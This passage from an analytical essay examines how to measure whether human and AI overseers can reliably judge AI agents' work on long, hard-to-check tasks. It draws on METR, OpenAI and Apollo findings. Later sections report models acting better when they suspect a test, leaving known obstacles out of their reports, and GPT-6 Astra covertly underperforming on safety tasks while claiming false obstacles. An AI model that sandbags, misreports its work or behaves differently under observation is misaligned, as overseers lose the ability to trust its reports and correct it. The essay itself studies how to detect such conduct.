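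A second approach is to compare tasks with fast and slow feedback. A missing bracket stops a program immediately, while a poor database design may cause trouble only after a year of growth. The experimenter can find out early whether the design is sound by running it on a simulated year of records, which the overseer has no time to do. Suppose oversight accuracy is 5 points lower on slow-feedback tasks than on fast-feedback tasks when the tasks take two hours, and 20 points lower when they take 16 hours. That would be good reason to expect even worse accuracy on long tasks with no feedback at all. If the gap stayed near zero as tasks got longer, the objection would be much weaker.

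The third approach is to use work whose correctness becomes clear later. The experimenter draws a random sample of a company's real work, records the overseers' verdicts, and waits to see which were right. Because she chooses the items before anyone knows which ones will have a clear outcome, the sample doesn't favor easy-to-check tasks. Some outcomes never become clear, however, so these tasks can still be overrepresented among the items she can score. She should report the share of items without a clear outcome for each length band and use it as u in the formula above.

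Waiting for outcomes also makes the results less current. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be eight times as long after a one-year wait.

### Agents on work that is hard to mark

Nobody seems to have run these comparisons across a wide range of task lengths. Most of the evidence is about how well agents do the work.

In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a model can presumably meet the bar without producing something METR would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

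Models did worse than people on the other task, scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that an AI overseer's accuracy on code may not carry over to work that depends on judgement. The result doesn't show how accuracy changes with length, and a philosophical argument is very different from a forty-hour project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) also found that an agent working on real issues from open-source projects performed substantially worse when METR scored its work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. Missing context and installation problems are unlikely to explain the drop. METR reviewed the issues by hand and concluded that agents could solve them without private information, since the developers' discussions were public, and it set up the software environment in advance. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a later note, which similarly concludes that many code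 changes passing the SWE-bench tests would not be merged into the project.

This finding, unlike the judgement tasks, directly concerns the ground truth in oversight studies. Suppose 60 of 100 programs pass the hidden tests, but the project's maintainers would accept only 30 of those and none of the rest. An overseer who always agrees with the maintainers flags all 40 failing programs and 30 of the 60 passing ones. Scored against the tests, she has a 50% false-alarm rate and a balanced accuracy of 75%. A second overseer, who judges only whether the programs work, could flag just the 40 failing ones and score 100%. Scored against the maintainers' decisions, the first overseer would get 100% and the second 79%. A study that uses only tests could therefore give the higher score to the overseer who is less useful to the maintainers.

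### OpenAI's internal estimates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task lengths are also estimates.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. It also reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

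These figures also depend on which outcomes OpenAI counts. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier edition, from September, excluded uncertain outcomes, so OpenAI's own records were filtered by whether outcomes could be checked. If 20 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeed at 46% of the other 80, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The figures also depend on what counts as success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

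Naam compares such internal figures with forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the forecast horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from differences in who is timed. Naam says an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the programmers in METR's measurements, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The exact ratio is uncertain because his OpenAI figure also includes an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks.

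None of this shows that overseers are less accurate on real work. An agent can fail a task whose result is easy to check, and people inside a company know things about its projects that the overseers in an experiment don't. But a higher failure rate does make an overseer's approval less reliable. The next table takes the overseer from earlier, who catches 80% of faulty work and flags 10% of sound work, and applies OpenAI's success rates:

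| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate | Share of approved work that is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 94% |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 79% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 71% |
| Code for running finished models | 25% | 60% |

The calculation assumes that every failure reaches the overseer as finished work. But some agents stop and ask for help, and those failures are easy to notice.

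### Witkin's criticism of METR's tasks

Oversight studies that borrow METR's tasks or methods share their weaknesses. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and the human times are unreliable. It quotes five differences that METR lists between its tasks and real ones. METR describes how these differences affect agents, and the last column here is an inference about overseers.

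| METR's tasks | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|
| Programs score them automatically | The overseer knows what a finished answer should look like |
| They involve no other agents | She doesn't have to judge how a supplier or rival would react |
| Few require economy with a limited resource | She can ignore waste |
| Few punish single mistakes | A small fault that she misses is less likely to make her verdict wrong |
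| The environment rarely changes by itself | She can rerun the work under the conditions the agent had |

All five probably make the work easier to check, which supports the objection. Witkin also notes that in METR's original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but comparing messier and less messy tasks would be just as useful for studying overseers. A study could score each task for messiness and check whether oversight accuracy falls faster with task length on the messier ones.

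His second complaint is that models may have seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

His third complaint is that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. Each task also had only about three successful completions on average.

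METR's published answers to common questions cover some of these points, though they don't mention Witkin. METR accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. It notes that the people it timed were experienced and were told to work quickly, but accepts that they probably took longer than an expert would in an ordinary job, because they had little context. The robustness test described earlier, which left out public tasks, only partly addresses contamination, since METR thinks a few long tasks had a large influence on its result. These answers don't settle whether people from METR's networks are typical.

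The effect of the pay scheme is less clear than Witkin suggests, because by his own account METR also paid bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus at the full rate. On a task that takes people four hours on average, at $75 an hour, working two extra hours would earn someone $150 in wages but might cost her the $300 bonus for being fastest. If she has a one-in-three chance of winning that bonus, it is worth $100 to her on average. The scheme therefore gives people who expect to lose a reason to slow down, but it also gives likely winners a reason to hurry.

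For oversight, errors in the human times mostly affect the horizontal axis. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem because they can change accuracy.

### Measuring deference when there is no right answer

Experimenters can study oversight even when a task has no single correct answer, by randomizing what the agent recommends. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. On four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip.

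Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Going along with a defensible suggestion isn't a mistake, so 86% is not an error rate. But the same design sets a limit on accuracy for decisions that do have a correct answer, even if nobody knows what it is. If people follow a randomly assigned recommendation with probability f, where f is at least 50%, their average accuracy can't exceed

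1.5 − f.

If an agent is right half the time and people accept 86% of its answers (f = 86%), their maximum accuracy is 64%. To reach it, they would have to be right every time the agent is right and 28% of the time when it is wrong. A study could calculate this maximum for each length band of open-ended work. If f rises from 60% on short tasks to 90% on long ones, the maximum falls from 90% to 60%. The maximum could be higher for people who defer to a more accurate agent.

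### Training against the overseer

Even with a representative set of tasks, the accuracy curve is specific to the agents tested, and training can change the errors agents make. Suppose an agent produces 100 faulty programs, 80 with obvious faults and 20 with subtle ones. The overseer catches 95% of the obvious faults and 30% of the subtle ones, so she catches 82% overall.

Now suppose training removes exactly the faults she caught, leaving four obvious faults and 14 subtle ones. If the agent keeps making those 18 faults and her chance of catching each kind stays the same, her catch rate falls to 44%, even though her ability hasn't changed and the agent has improved. A company that relied on the old curve would expect her to catch about 15 of the 18, but she would catch about eight.

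Real training can be better or worse than this. Removing obvious faults may teach the agent to avoid subtle ones too, but training also rewards faulty work that the overseer approves, so subtle faults could become more common.

The experimenter can track this drift by saving work from several points during training and having the same kind of overseer judge all of it in random order. She also needs ground truth that wasn't used in training. Planted errors alone can't reveal the drift, because they stay the same while the agent's natural errors change during training.

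A new model also needs a new test, because detection depends on how strong the monitor is relative to the agent. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An overseer who relies on the agent's summary could become less accurate after such an update, even if the agent's work were no worse.

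### Agents that suspect a test

METR's progress report states that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do behave better in tests. The faults in a study may therefore be mostly honest mistakes, while real work also includes faults that the agent conceals. The share of honest mistakes that overseers catch is weak evidence of how many concealed faults they would catch.

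Training meant to make agents more honest can make it harder to measure whether they behave the same way outside tests. Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models against covert actions and tested them on 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare cases of serious misbehaviour remained. After training, the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. More recently, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

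METR is exploring highly realistic simulations, although it is unclear whether they are feasible, and ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. An easier option for an oversight study is to use attempts that agents made during ordinary work, before anyone chose them for the study. An AI overseer may also recognize a test and check more carefully than usual, so the experimenter should mix some study items into the overseer's normal workload.

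### How matched tasks exposed GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused (*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, as quoted by Zvi). In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

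OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the code in each pair was technically identical, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. OpenAI used a hidden list of graded items to measure how much the model completed. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

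Either score alone would look like ordinary failure on a hard task. The comparison was informative because both versions were equally difficult and OpenAI could measure success without relying on the monitors. Small studies could easily miss such a gap. Detecting a difference between 10% and 16% four times out of five takes about 490 independent items in each version, though matching the tasks should reduce that number.

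The experiment doesn't give a catch rate for the monitors, because the six-point gap is a difference between averages and can't show which runs the model held back on. In its internal records, OpenAI found explicit decisions to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, so a monitor that looks only for explicit decisions would find few cases.

The gap appears to be related to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. It stayed at 4.7 points when OpenAI removed the runs with open refusals or a stated intention to conceal, but shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, so even a well-meant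 instruction from an experimenter can change what an overseer has to catch.

The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the training graders scored covert underperformance higher than both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader caused the behaviour, but it is an example of an overseer that could reward the faults it is meant to catch.

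### Checks for any study

A reader who wants to know whether an accuracy curve applies to her own work can ask these questions:

- **How many tasks did the researchers leave out because they couldn't establish the answer?** They should give the share for each length band. If half of the long tasks are missing, the result applies only to the half that remains.
- **Did the overseer have help that real overseers lack?** Look for complete requirements, a numerical target or a quick way to run the work. A comparison with and without that help is better than an assurance that it didn't matter.
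- **Who decided that the sound work was sound?** If the answer is only "the tests", someone should have reviewed a sample as a whole.
- **Do the faults include ones that the agent made during ordinary work?** Results for planted errors alone can be too optimistic.
- **Which agent did the work, and did its training use this overseer or a similar one?** If it did, look for results from after that training. A newer agent needs at least a small new test.
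- **Could the agent or an AI overseer tell that it was in a test?** The study should compare behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, or use work collected before the study began.
- **Is the work that the reader cares about longer or harder to mark than anything in the study?** A fitted curve can support a cautious forecast for somewhat longer tasks of the same kind. It can't support a forecast for a different kind of work, such as going from database migrations to research plans, without at least a few such items whose truth emerged later.
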